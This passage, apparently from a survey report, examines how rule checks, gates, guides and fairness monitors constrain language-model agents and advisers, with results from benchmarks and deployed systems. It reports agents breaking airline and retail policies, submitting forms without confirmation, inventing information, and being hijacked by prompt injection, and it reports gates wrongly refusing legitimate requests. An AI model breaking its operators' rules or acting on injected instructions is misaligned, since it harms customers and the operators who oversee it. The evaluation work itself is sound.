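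Changing the interface can make some conversational rules checkable. In *Embedding Safe AI Assistants into Web Apps with LLMASP*, Alviano, Capalbo and colleagues let an assistant open panels and fill in forms on a web page after an answer set solver has checked its interpretation of the request. The user still has to press a button to submit the form. An airline could do the same with a "Confirm booking" button. The gate would then need only a record of the click, and no model would have to decide whether "sounds good" meant yes.

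Other rules require the agent to take several steps in order, and the agent might skip one without making a call that a gate could refuse. When a customer's mobile data stops working, for instance, the agent may have to diagnose the fault, tell the customer which setting to change and confirm that the change worked. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that turns the policy into a graph of such steps. Before the agent replies to each message, a second model identifies where the conversation is in the graph and gives the agent the next step.

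PolicyGuide raised the share of τ²-bench's telecom tasks that GPT-5.4 got right in all four attempts from 0.19 to 0.61, while PolicyGuard raised it only to 0.20. On retail tasks, where few rules concern the order of steps, PolicyGuide raised the share from 0.60 to 0.61. One would expect this pattern from Schneider's result, since a guide can prompt a missing step and a gate can't.

PolicyGuide does not guarantee that it will block unauthorised changes. It intercepts only the first one after each customer message, so an agent that immediately tries again will succeed. In a separate audit of telecom conversations, only 56% of those with PolicyGuide reached the right result with every required step in order, compared with 18% of those without it. The guide costs about $0.40 per conversation.

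### Whether stronger models still need gates

Even Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules when it ran without a gate. It committed 11 violations on Soteria's 50 airline tasks, compared with 25 to 29 for each of the three smaller models. On retail tasks it committed 17, more than Gemini 3 Flash's 13. These figures may overstate the danger, because some violations were skipped checks that may not have affected the outcome, and the models ran with little reasoning.

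In Zhang and colleagues' purchasing project, more reasoning raised the 235B model's score with only the transcript from 0.38 to 0.80, and the gate no longer scored significantly higher than the instruction. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 runs with reasoning and no gate, although its true failure rate could still be about one in ten. The brief for those runs stated that each step should happen once. Without that sentence, the model succeeded in 16 of 32 runs.

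Newer models still make mistakes with rules they are given, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Those tests did not measure forbidden actions, but an agent that misapplies a refund rule will sometimes issue the wrong refund.

As models improve, a gate's own errors matter more. Suppose a gate stops a forbidden call in a fraction *a* of all calls and wrongly refuses a legitimate one in a fraction *b*. If a violation costs *H* and a wrongful refusal costs *C*, the gate is worthwhile when

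*aH* > *bC*.

If one call in a thousand is forbidden and the gate wrongly refuses one in a hundred, the gate is worth using only if a violation does more than ten times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A better model attempts fewer forbidden calls, but the rate of wrongful refusals depends mainly on the rules and records. In the PolicyGuard tests, a fixed-code gate helped GPT-5.4, which often failed to refuse when it should have. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already refused correctly in nearly every such task, and the same gate cut its success rate from 50% to 19% on tasks that required a change.

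When a rule is clear and the records are complete, *b* can be close to zero, and a compiled gate like those in *NOMOS* runs in microseconds. The gate is then worth having even if the model rarely breaks the rule. For example, if a bank's agent makes a million transfers a day and errs once in ten thousand, it makes a hundred forbidden transfers a day.

Gates also protect agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. On the DTap benchmark, *LEANGUARD* cut the success rate of direct injections from 57.9% to 5.9%. The attacks that still succeeded presumably used calls that the policy allows, which a gate does not refuse.

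## Bias among permitted recommendations

Omar has two permitted plans, Databases with either Data Structures or Networks. Lina has the same transcript and credit limit, and asks the same question. If the adviser usually recommends Data Structures to men with that transcript and Networks to women, every answer passes every check, but the adviser treats people differently because of their sex.

The assumption that the choice among permitted recommendations is unbiased therefore needs separate evidence. Lugones and colleagues admit that Aurora "cannot eliminate the intrinsic biases of the underlying model", but argue that giving the model only validated options leaves fewer opportunities for bias. An inherited bias is a systematic preference that a system takes from the language model inside it.

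### Where bias can enter

Bias can begin when the software reads the request. If it misclassifies requests in halting English as out of scope more often than other requests, more of the students who wrote them get a fallback message instead of a plan. The model may then favour one permitted option, or list it first. Bias can also affect the tone, for instance if the model calls the same plan "a good challenge" to one student and "very demanding" to another. Both phrases are consistent with the record, so a faithfulness check would accept them.

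Bias can come from the rules and records as well as from the model. If a college is slow to enter credits earned elsewhere, most of the wrongful refusals will affect transfer students, and a better language model would not prevent these errors.

Aurora's checks before generation restrict only which options the model can choose. The model has no choice when only one plan is permitted, but with two it can still recommend one to every man and the other to every woman, which is the largest possible gap between the sexes.

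Some evidence suggests that shorter lists reduce models' bias towards early options. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with 5 to 160 options, only one of them correct. As the list grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly favoured early options. Lengthening the prompt with irrelevant text didn't produce the same pattern, so the number of options seems to matter in itself. This supports Lugones and colleagues on the order of options, but the experiment didn't test whether a shorter list makes a model treat men and women more alike.

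### Why checking single answers can't detect discrimination

A validator examines one answer at a time, whereas discrimination is a difference between the answers given to people who are alike in every relevant respect. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, provide the theory behind this distinction. They describe a system as the set *T* of all its possible executions. An ordinary rule is a set *P* of acceptable executions, and the system obeys it if

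*T* ⊆ *P*,

which means that every execution is acceptable by itself. Prerequisites and credit limits are rules of this kind. Other requirements concern the whole set. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all executions. Whether a three-second response is acceptable depends on how long the others take, so nobody can judge it alone. They call such a requirement a hyperproperty. It is a collection **H** of acceptable sets of executions, and the system satisfies it if

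*T* ∈ **H**.

The requirement that men and women with the same record get each plan equally often also applies to the whole set, so checking Lina's answer alone cannot show whether the system meets it. A validator could reject an answer that gave her sex as the reason for a recommendation, but a biased model can make the same recommendation without giving a reason.

The program can avoid this limitation by comparing answers. *CertiFair* (2022) uses this idea to verify the fairness of neural networks. It combines two copies of a network into one larger program, so that a requirement on pairs of inputs becomes an ordinary requirement on the combined program. The equivalent check for an adviser is to submit Lina's request twice, once with her sex changed, and compare the results.

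### How filtering can widen a gap

Clarkson and Schneider also show that removing some of a system's possible behaviours can never break a rule about single executions, but can break a rule about the set of executions. In their example, a system outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system meets the requirement that they should not depend on it. Removing every behaviour except outputting the secret violates the requirement, because the only possible output is then the secret itself.

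A validator also removes some of a model's behaviours. In the following example, which uses invented figures, a model suggests plans to two groups of students with the same records. The software discards the invalid plans and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one, as constrained decoding does with tokens.

| | Plan X | Plan Y | Invalid plans | Plan X after filtering | Plan Y after filtering |
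|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 17% | 83% |

Filtering widens the gap between the groups' chances of getting plan X from 20 to 33 percentage points. If *i* is the share of invalid plans in a group, filtering divides the share of each valid plan by 1 − *i*. Here *i* is 40% in both groups, so the gap grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.6. The ratio between the groups' chances remains three to one, but more students now get a different plan because of their group.

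Filtering would close the gap if group 2 had instead started with 10% for plan X, 10% for plan Y and 80% invalid plans, because both groups would then get plan X half the time. It can also create a gap if the groups start with the same share of plan X but different shares of invalid plans. Aurora's results may not follow this arithmetic exactly, because its model receives the permitted courses before it writes and may weigh them differently. But a college can't tell how fair the complete system will be by testing the model alone.

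### Advice to students who differ in one trait

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which six models read short descriptions of school students and gave a counsellor's judgement. The researchers changed only the label, from "a student" to, for example, "a low-income student" or "an Asian female student". With 15 labels, nine levels of detail and ten kinds of decision, the experiment produced 243,000 answers on a scale from 1 to 4.

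When the description contained only the label, low-income students scored 0.59 below the unlabelled student in graduation planning and affluent students scored 0.39 above, a gap of almost one point on a four-point scale. In college counselling, low-income students scored 0.42 below and affluent students 0.47 above. Some results contradicted familiar human prejudices. African American girls, for example, scored 0.37 above the unlabelled student in college counselling.

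More information reduced the differences. Vague descriptions, such as "hardworking and engaged in class", produced an average bias of 0.19 in either direction, compared with 0.07 for descriptions that included grades and attendance. This is better support for Aurora's design than the small number of options, because Aurora gives its model a student's actual course history. However, that history lists the courses passed and may include little about how well the student did.

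The benefit also depended on the model. GPT-5.2 showed no significant bias for 13 of the 14 labelled groups. Even with average grades and attendance figures, DeepSeek Reasoner rated labelled students 0.29 higher on average than unlabelled ones. Aurora's model derives from an earlier DeepSeek reasoning model, so this result is a good reason to test it, though it may behave differently.

The experiment measured ratings rather than choices between permitted courses. An adviser that rates a student's prospects lower will probably suggest less ambitious plans or describe them more discouragingly, but the experiment didn't test that. Comparisons with an unlabelled student can also mislead, because nearly every label raised the rating when a description was vague and negative. A group could therefore score above the unlabelled student without scoring above other groups.

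In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to suggest master's programmes for 360 profiles, which combined three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities. The models were asked for programmes where the person had a good chance of acceptance. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or Britain. The table gives the average prestige of the recommended universities by the applicant's stated financial background. A score of 1 means first place in a world ranking, and 0 means 1,200th or lower.

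| Model | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Shailya and colleagues regard this as gatekeeping, because many prestigious universities offer scholarships. But applicants who mention that they have little money may want cheaper universities, so income could be a relevant difference. The gender pattern is harder to defend. The models steered men towards engineering and computer science and women towards social sciences, and women still received many social-policy suggestions even when the prompt described a strong engineering background.

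Changing the prompt was a poor remedy. When the team asked for universities that were accessible from the applicant's region, Llama's average prestige score fell from 0.85 to 0.54, while its geographical accessibility score rose only from 0.31 to 0.40. Indian and Brazilian universities remained almost absent. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to newer ones.

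### Preferences that affect every user

A model can also favour the same option for every user. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models what to study, which career to choose, what company to start and where to invest, with five recommendations per answer. Artificial intelligence appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. There is no agreed figure for how often it should appear, so this alone doesn't establish bias.

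Their experiment on salaries is stronger evidence. They matched American jobs in AI with similar jobs outside it and asked the models to estimate the pay. Changing only the job title to the AI version raised the estimate by 10%, whereas the AI jobs paid 2.7% more than their matches. An adviser with the same tendency might recommend Machine Learning over Databases to men and women equally often, so comparing the two groups would not detect it.

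Popularity has a similar effect. *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked for academic literature tended to recommend recent, highly cited papers with many authors. Such papers may be good recommendations, but a little-known paper that suits the reader better is less likely to appear.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines*, propose a correction called NPRec that leaves the language model unchanged. A model first writes short descriptions of the interests it finds in people's past choices. A separate program scores how well each description *e* fits a user *u*, an item *i* and the item's popularity *p*. It then replaces the user and item with neutral stand-ins, keeps the popularity, and subtracts the new score:

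*q*(*e* | *u*, *i*, *p*) − *q*ᵣₑ𝒻(*e* | *p*).

If "likes superhero films" scores 0.8 for a viewer and 0.7 for the neutral stand-in, the difference is only 0.1. "Likes slow family dramas" might score 0.6 and 0.1, a difference of 0.5, so it would carry more weight in the recommendation. Li and colleagues report less popularity bias and better recommendations on three datasets. They keep some influence of popularity because people's histories partly reflect which items they had a chance to encounter. The scoring program also learns from past choices, so it may preserve other biases in them.

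An option's position can affect a model's choice as much as its price does. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had three models choose among eight products in randomly shuffled positions on a simulated shopping page. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, but about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Sonnet and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the effect persisted when they received a plain data list instead of a page.

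Text in the records can also shift a model's choices, even when a fact-checker would have no grounds for rejecting it. When another model rewrote one product's description without inventing features, that product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model made the purchases.

### Ranking outside the model

The most direct remedy is to have ordinary software sort the permitted options by a stated criterion and use the model only to explain the result. If the criterion uses only the transcript and the request, Omar and Lina get the same recommendation. Sorting is also more accurate than the model for simple criteria. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small.

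Somebody still has to choose the ranking criterion and defend it. Aurora's unlock weight, for example, suits some students better than others, and ranking courses by past enrolment would introduce popularity bias. When a request is vague, the language model first has to infer the student's interests, and its biases can re-enter at that step. A neutral ranking also doesn't control the tone of the explanation.

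If a college still wants the model to choose, it can shuffle the options, run the model several times and combine the answers. In Lin and colleagues' tests with 160 options, shuffling improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Splitting the list into small groups and comparing the winners improved it by a similar amount. Both methods require more computation. Du and Liu (2026) point out in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* that models may also prefer certain labels, such as "A", whatever option they stand for. The software should therefore shuffle the labels separately from the positions. Shuffling won't remove a preference for AI courses, because the model recognises them wherever they appear.

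### Showing every permitted option

Omar could see both plans and decide for himself. This prevents the model from hiding an option, and it takes little effort when there are only two. But a toy shop with thousands of permitted products can't show a customer all of them, and even 20 plans would take a student a long time to compare.

The list still needs an order, and people, like models, are influenced by order. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment in which people favoured early positions far more than most of the language models did. Showing the full list may therefore replace a model's position bias with a stronger human one. Randomising the order for each student spreads the advantage of early positions evenly over the courses, but a student may still choose the first plan because it is first. The descriptions also need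 the same wording for everyone, which templates can provide.

### Paired tests

A college can test the adviser before students use it by comparing its answers to pairs of requests that differ in only one trait, as Adamczyk and colleagues did. A consistent difference between the answers must come from that trait. A single pair isn't enough if the model's answers vary at random, since Omar and Lina might have received different plans by chance. The college therefore needs to repeat each pair or test many different ones, and pay for all the model calls.

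The test should cover the complete system, including the validator, because filtering can change a gap. It should compare the wording of the answers as well as the courses, although comparing wording is harder to automate.

Changing the user's sex or income can't reveal a preference that the system applies to every user. Testers can find some of these preferences by changing a trait of the option instead, as Trabelsi and colleagues did with job titles and Allouah and colleagues did with positions. Both kinds of test find only the biases that testers thought to look for. A system that treats "male student" and "female student" alike may still respond differently to first names or writing styles.

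For the same reason, removing sex and income from the prompt helps but doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Adamczyk and colleagues cite research in which models inferred a person's economic background from their name. Test results can also become outdated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference in the shopping experiment switched from the bottom row to the top, so a college should repeat its tests after every update.

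### Monitoring many answers

Tests use invented students, while a monitor follows what happens to real ones. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, describe a program that can raise an alarm when a decision becomes more common for one group than for another. If *A* means that the adviser recommends the Data Structures plan and *G* is the student's group, the requirement is

|P(*A* | *G* = 1) − P(*A* | *G* = 0)| ≤ ε,

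where ε is the largest difference the college will accept.

Baumeister and colleagues tried the program on content-moderation decisions by the Google Play Store in December 2025. Software made over 90% of the decisions about Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share often fell below 80%, but it approached 100% at weekends. This pattern is visible only across many decisions. It doesn't prove unfair treatment, and they suggest a shortage of moderators who know the language as a possible cause.

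An adviser's monitor would face the same difficulty. If more men than women ask about operating systems, the adviser may properly recommend different courses to them. The college can limit the comparison to students with similar transcripts and requests, but that leaves fewer answers. By a standard statistical formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 45% requires about 1,600 answers per group, while a difference between 50% and 30% requires about 90. A small department might never collect enough answers to detect the smaller difference, whereas a paired test can generate as many as needed.

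If the figures are checked after every answer, an ordinary 95% margin of error will eventually produce a false alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors whose error bounds hold across all checks at once, and demonstrates them on bank loans and college admissions.

Another kind of monitor compares individuals. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes one that stores every past case and raises an alarm when two similar people get very different results. It also retrieves the earlier cases so a person can examine them. But with Omar's two plans, it would raise an alarm even if the adviser had chosen between them by tossing a coin. It can't catch a bias that affects everyone equally, and it requires the college to keep every past decision, while a group monitor needs only running totals.

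Group monitors require data on who belongs to which group. A college that wants to check whether its adviser treats poorer students fairly must collect information about students' incomes, which it might otherwise have kept out of the system. It can store this information separately from the adviser, so that the monitor can use it but the language model never receives it.

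## Results in medicine, finance and customer service

Lugones and colleagues tested Aurora on simulated students, and τ²-bench uses simulated airline customers. Simulations and benchmarks are easy to repeat, but they don't show what people do with a checked answer, such as approving it without reading it. A few systems have been tested with real users or put into routine use.

### Reports on damaged medical devices

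*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that helps a German engineer write damage reports on medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. The engineer, who helped develop it, is a sworn expert witness whose duty of confidentiality rules out sending case files to a cloud service. The system therefore runs on a desktop computer, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on 899 past reports.

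Before the model writes a section, logical rules test whether the engineer has supplied enough information. One rule for describing the damage accepts either of two combinations:

(device type ∧ serial number ∧ category) ∨ (category ∧ damage description ∧ party involved).

If the serial number is missing, the first combination fails, but the second may still succeed. If both fail, the software doesn't call the model. These rules only prevent the model from writing with too little information. They don't determine what it may recommend, as Aurora's rules do, so HAIMEDA also has to check the finished text.

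For dates, numbers and identifiers, that second check uses pattern matching. It treats 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date, and flags an identifier that differs from the source by one character. For whole statements, the software combines five measures of similarity between the report and the engineer's notes. To test the checks, Sigloch and Benzmüller planted false values and statements in some texts and removed information from others, with 100 runs for each component:

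| What the software checks | Method | Invented items detected | Missing items detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Semantic rules | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | Text similarity | 72% | 65% |

The rules can't test an invented statement because there is no single value to compare it with. Suppose the notes record damage during transport, and the model writes that the device fell off a trolley during transport. No date or number is wrong, and the sentence is close enough to the notes that a similarity check may accept it. Sigloch and Benzmüller found that such elaborations were one of three common kinds of false statement. Another was stock phrasing the model had picked up from past reports that was wrong for the case. The third was a slightly altered identifier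 in the middle of a sentence. Software has to find an identifier before it can compare it, which may explain why pattern matching missed 17% of the invented values.

The tests included correct statements, but the results don't show how many of them the software wrongly flagged, so the detection rates are hard to judge.

The team then timed the engineer on three standard reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. With HAIMEDA, writing time fell by half and research in documents by a third, while the final review took twice as long. Overall, the engineer saved 30% of the time. These percentages imply that review took at most about 13% of the engineer's time without HAIMEDA. The same changes would save no time for someone who spent a third of their time on review.

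Six reports by one person are too few to establish the size of the saving. The trial also didn't count errors in the finished reports or include a version of HAIMEDA without the checks. The time saved on writing probably comes from the language model, and some of the extra review may come from the checks, which prompt the engineer to resolve each discrepancy.

### Directions for taking medicines

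Amazon Pharmacy has tested its checks on a much larger scale. When a doctor sends a prescription, a technician rewrites the directions in plain language and a pharmacist verifies them. If the drug is methotrexate, typing "once daily" where the doctor wrote "once weekly" can kill the patient. A near miss is a mistake that the pharmacist catches.

Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, describe MEDIC, a system that suggests directions to the technician. A small language model extracts the verb, dose, route, frequency and any other details from the doctor's text. Ordinary code then assembles a sentence using a database of medicines. The code makes no suggestion if any of these conditions holds:

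- the extracted details conflict with the database;
- a component, such as the dose, has more than one value;
- there is a dose but no verb;
- the frequency is missing;
- the medicine is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

The team had people review suggestions for 1,200 past prescriptions and count errors that could have led to a near miss. A version of T5, an older language model, trained on 1.5 million pairs of directions, made 1.51 times as many errors as MEDIC. The best version of Claude, from the models available in 2023, made 4.38 times as many errors as MEDIC, including an extra bedtime dose of insulin.

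MEDIC made fewer errors than T5 overall because it declined to make suggestions for about 20% of the prescriptions. For every 100 errors MEDIC made on the rest, T5 made about 58 on the same prescriptions and another 93 on those MEDIC had declined. On these figures, a system that used T5's suggestions but stopped whenever MEDIC's rules did would have made 42% fewer errors than MEDIC. The rules were valuable because they identified the prescriptions on which T5 was likely to fail, which T5's own confidence scores did not.

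Pais and colleagues next ran MEDIC in the working pharmacy. Near misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%) compared with the pharmacy's previous software. That software also combined rules with machine learning, so the figure doesn't show the effect of adding rules to a model. The study compared results before and after MEDIC's introduction, so other changes in the pharmacy could have contributed to the fall.

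Near misses include only the errors that pharmacists catch, so a fall could mean that technicians pass on fewer errors or that pharmacists miss more of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that technicians used to pass on 1,000 errors and pharmacists caught 990. A 33% fall leaves 663 near misses. If technicians now pass on 670 errors, pharmacists catch the same share as before and about 7 errors reach patients. But if technicians pass on 700, pharmacists miss 37, almost four times as many as before. The human review of the 1,200 prescriptions showed that MEDIC's suggestions were good, which makes the first explanation more likely, but the trial didn't count errors that reached patients.

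MEDIC can also compare the technician's version with the doctor's, which would expose the methotrexate error. It flagged 95.1% of the errors in past near misses, but did worse on wrong verbs and dosage forms, mainly because the database was incomplete. Pais and colleagues say performance in the working pharmacy differed from the 95.1% because of unpredictable staff behaviour, system limits and poor data. Another post, AWS's *Amazon Pharmacy Improved Prescription Processing Time by 90% with Gen AI*, gives a figure for speed, which has no direct bearing on safety.

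### Bookings, tickets and course enrolment

A Stanford trial came closer to isolating what a program contributes when the model stays the same. *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents Genie, a framework in which developers specify each task as a kind of form. The form lists the information the agent needs, the conditions for requesting each item, and the actions that follow.

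A language model converts each message from the user into updates to the form and database queries. Ordinary code then decides what the agent does next, and the model only words the reply. If a student enrolling in a course asks how many units it can carry, the code looks up the answer, finds that the student hasn't chosen a number, and has the model give the answer and ask the student to choose. Before any action with lasting effects, such as submitting the form, the agent has to ask the student to confirm.

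Joshi and colleagues recruited 62 people, gave each a set task and randomly assigned them to one of two systems that looked identical. Both used GPT-4 Turbo and could query the same databases. The comparison system received all its instructions at once and decided for itself when to call a tool. The researchers read the conversations and judged how many users reached their goal:

| Task | GPT-4 Turbo with instructions and tools | GPT-4 Turbo with Genie |
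|---|---|---|
| Reserve a restaurant table | 54.5% | 91.6% |
| Submit a support ticket | 0% | 80.0% |
| Enrol in two courses | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| All tasks | 21.8% | 82.8% |

Only about ten people used each system for each task, but the overall difference is too large to be due to chance. The comparison system often submitted forms too early or without confirmation. It also invented information in 16 of 31 conversations, despite having access to the databases.

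However, Genie both keeps a formal record of the conversation and takes the choice of the next step away from the model, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two changes. A better record alone might have prevented many of the failures, since the comparison system followed its instructions less reliably as conversations went on.

GPT-4 Turbo is also much weaker than the models of late 2026, which would probably complete more of these tasks without help. Genie, too, depends on the model to interpret messages. It interpreted 91.4% of them correctly overall but only 85.8% in the ticket task, which had the most forms. When the agent answers a question, it repeats its interpretation so the user can notice a mistake.

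### Planning a trip around the world

The oneworld airline alliance sells round-the-world tickets with up to 16 stages. Its fare rules limit how many cities a traveller may visit in each region and in what order. Elemental Cognition, an AI company, built a planner for these tickets that went into routine use on oneworld's website. A solver for answer set programming produces every itinerary, and a language model presents the results in conversation.

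In May 2023, oneworld (2023) reported that customers in the first trials were four times as likely to create a bookable itinerary with the planner as with the standard interface. Google Cloud's later customer story, *oneworld*, reports a fivefold increase in conversions, the visits that lead to a booking. Both results come from real customers, and a tool that helps people complete such a complicated purchase is useful. But the old interface had no chatbot, so the increase could come from the conversation, the solver or the new design. If customers chose which tool to use, keen travellers may also have been more likely to try the planner.

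One benchmark tests the solver separately from the interface. In *Beyond LLMs*, Chu-Carroll, Beck and colleagues (2024) shuffled the cities in 137 itineraries from the planner's logs and had both the planner and GPT-4 put them in order. GPT-4's prompt included the fare rules. Its itineraries were valid in 77% of cases and the shortest possible in 51%, while the planner's were always both. When the team replaced the fare rules with a single instruction to group cities by continent, GPT-4's share of valid itineraries rose to 84%, but this shortcut would fail whenever a rule required a different order.

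Elemental Cognition also deployed a degree planner at an unnamed university. Chu-Carroll and colleagues tested a simplified version on 40 requests in eight business majors. The planner produced valid plans for all of them, while GPT-4 did so for 10%. When GPT-4 checked its own invalid plans, it identified only 42% as invalid.

The perfect scores mean the plans obeyed the rules Elemental Cognition had encoded, but the team didn't test those rules against a separate set. GPT-4 is also old, and the Qwen model that Cao and colleagues later tested did far better on degree plans, though with different requirements.

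### Questions about company accounts

In finance, VERAFI shows how small the contribution of rules can be once a model has good sources and tools. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025), in *VERAFI*, tested it on questions about the filings of four American companies. They added one component at a time, and another language model judged the answers:

| Version | Judged correct | Gain in percentage points |
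|---|---|---|
| Basic search by meaning | 33.3% | |
| With a second model to rerank the search results | 52.4% | 19.1 |
| With a calculator, Python and web search as well | 90.4% | 38.0 |
| With policy rules as well | 94.7% | 4.3 |

Akinfaderin and Subramanian highlight an 81% relative improvement, from 52.4% to 94.7%. About a tenth of that gain comes from the rules and the rest from the tools.

The more than 80 rules cover accounting standards, filing requirements and arithmetic. One defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. Suppose a company earns $10 million in a year when its assets grow from $80 million to $120 million. Its return is 10% on average assets but 8.3% on year-end assets. A rule like this can prevent the model from using the wrong definition, an error that better arithmetic would not prevent.

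Amazon's software translates the policies into logic, and VERAFI then places the rules in the model's prompt as guidance. No solver enforces them, so the model can ignore them. The experiment therefore measures how much it helps to tell the model the rules. The "verified" in VERAFI's full name, Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence, doesn't mean that a symbolic validator has approved the answer.

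Even that benefit is uncertain. Akinfaderin and Subramanian don't state the number of questions, but the published hit rates for the search methods are all close to multiples of 1/21, which suggests there were about 21. In that case, 4.3 points would be less than one question. The two prompts also differed in other ways. For example, only the second asked for a concise professional report.

### How organisations use Amazon's checks

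Three organisations have published details of how they use Automated Reasoning checks, Amazon's service for comparing an answer with logical rules. One of them, PitCrew, sells AI agents to financial firms. According to AWS, PitCrew has encoded 40 policies, and three of its agents routinely use them to check marketing material and regulatory forms. Cross-referencing that used to take two weeks now takes 30 minutes, and social media posts that used to wait three days for review are cleared in 30 seconds. Most of those three days was presumably spent in a queue, so the reduction in work is smaller.

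At Amazon Logistics, engineers use the checks to review proposals for electric-vehicle charging points. Claude extracts values such as cable sizes from each proposal, and the solver compares them with the technical rules. AWS reports that this cut about 8 hours of cross-referencing to minutes. An engineer still makes every decision, which provides some protection if Claude extracts a wrong value.

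First Education & Technology Group, an Australian company, tried the checks on MarsLadder, an AI learning platform for students. *Operationalising Responsible AI in Education* (Wang, 2026) describes a proof of concept that condensed a school safety framework into ten rules on matters such as personal data and student safety. Students can't see any of the answer until the check has finished, and the checks initially added 8 to 13 seconds, about two-thirds of the total response time. Amazon's specialists helped reduce the delay to as little as 1.5 seconds, depending on where the software ran.

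None of the three accounts includes an error rate, and all come from companies that sell the service or work built on it. In published tests with unreviewed rules, the checks approved only about 15% of correct answers. PitCrew's rules may do much better, but the time saved depends on the share of posts the checks can clear without human review, which AWS doesn't report.

### The cost of writing and maintaining rules

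Of these authors, only Wang gives figures for the work of writing rules. Early estimates from the MarsLadder project were that Amazon's tools could cut the initial effort by up to 80% and later compliance work by 50%. The estimates come from PwC Australia, a consultancy that worked on the project, and are based on ten rules, a small set with few interactions to review.

Chu-Carroll and colleagues concede that their approach costs more to develop than prompting a model. To reduce the cost, Elemental Cognition has developers write rules in Cogent, a restricted form of English that a compiler turns into logic, with a language model suggesting the wording. According to Google Cloud, the flight planner took six months to build and deploy, but that includes work on the interface and a year's worth of airline schedules as well as the fare rules.

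The facts also have to be kept up to date. MEDIC imports new medicines daily from public American databases and combines them with a catalogue that pharmacists and technicians maintain. The public sources cover about 99% of the medicines that Amazon Pharmacy handles. Pais and colleagues also needed experts to label 1,000 directions for training. They don't report the cost of this work, so it can't be compared with the savings from fewer near misses.

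### What the studies count

The results are hard to compare because each study measured a different outcome:

| System | Furthest stage reported | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAIMEDA | Trial with one expert | The expert working without it | Planted errors detected, time per report |
| MEDIC | Experiment in a working pharmacy | The pharmacy's previous software | Errors that pharmacists caught |
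| Genie | Trial with 62 recruited users | The same model with tools and instructions | Tasks completed |
| Flight planner | Routine use | The standard booking interface | Bookable itineraries, bookings |
| VERAFI | Benchmark | The same agent without the rules | Answers judged correct |
| PitCrew | Routine use | Manual review | Time |
| Amazon Logistics | Use by engineers | Manual review | Time |
| MarsLadder | Proof of concept | Estimated effort without the tools | Delay, estimated effort |

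No study counted the errors that reached the people relying on the answers. That number depends on how often the model is wrong and on how much both the software and any human reviewer catch. If a model makes *n* errors, the software catches a share *d*, and a reviewer catches a share *h* of the rest, the number that get through is

*n*(1 − *d*)(1 − *h*).

HAIMEDA's detection rates are estimates of *d* for planted errors. With 100 invented statements and *d* = 0.72, 28 would reach the engineer. If the engineer caught 90% of those (*h* = 0.9), about 3 would remain in the reports. If the software's approval made the engineer less careful and *h* fell to 0.5, 14 would remain. Sigloch and Benzmüller didn't test for this overconfidence. Time saved doesn't show how many errors remain, because a reviewer can save time by checking less.

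The most important missing comparison is between two versions of a system with the same model, records and human reviewers, only one of which has a solver enforcing the rules. Genie's trial comes closest, but it also changed how the agent kept track of the conversation. VERAFI's last step changed little except the rules, but didn't enforce them. Adding a third version, with the rules in the prompt and no solver, would show whether enforcing the rules does more than stating them, as Zhang and colleagues' experiments did for agents.

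Such a trial would have to be large where errors are rare. By a standard formula, it would need about 2,300 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% in the share of wrong answers. Someone who doesn't know which version produced each answer would have to review them all. Amazon Pharmacy could easily collect that many, since it drew 1.6 million directions from a single year's records for its study, but it would be too many for HAIMEDA's engineer, whose model learned from 899 past reports.
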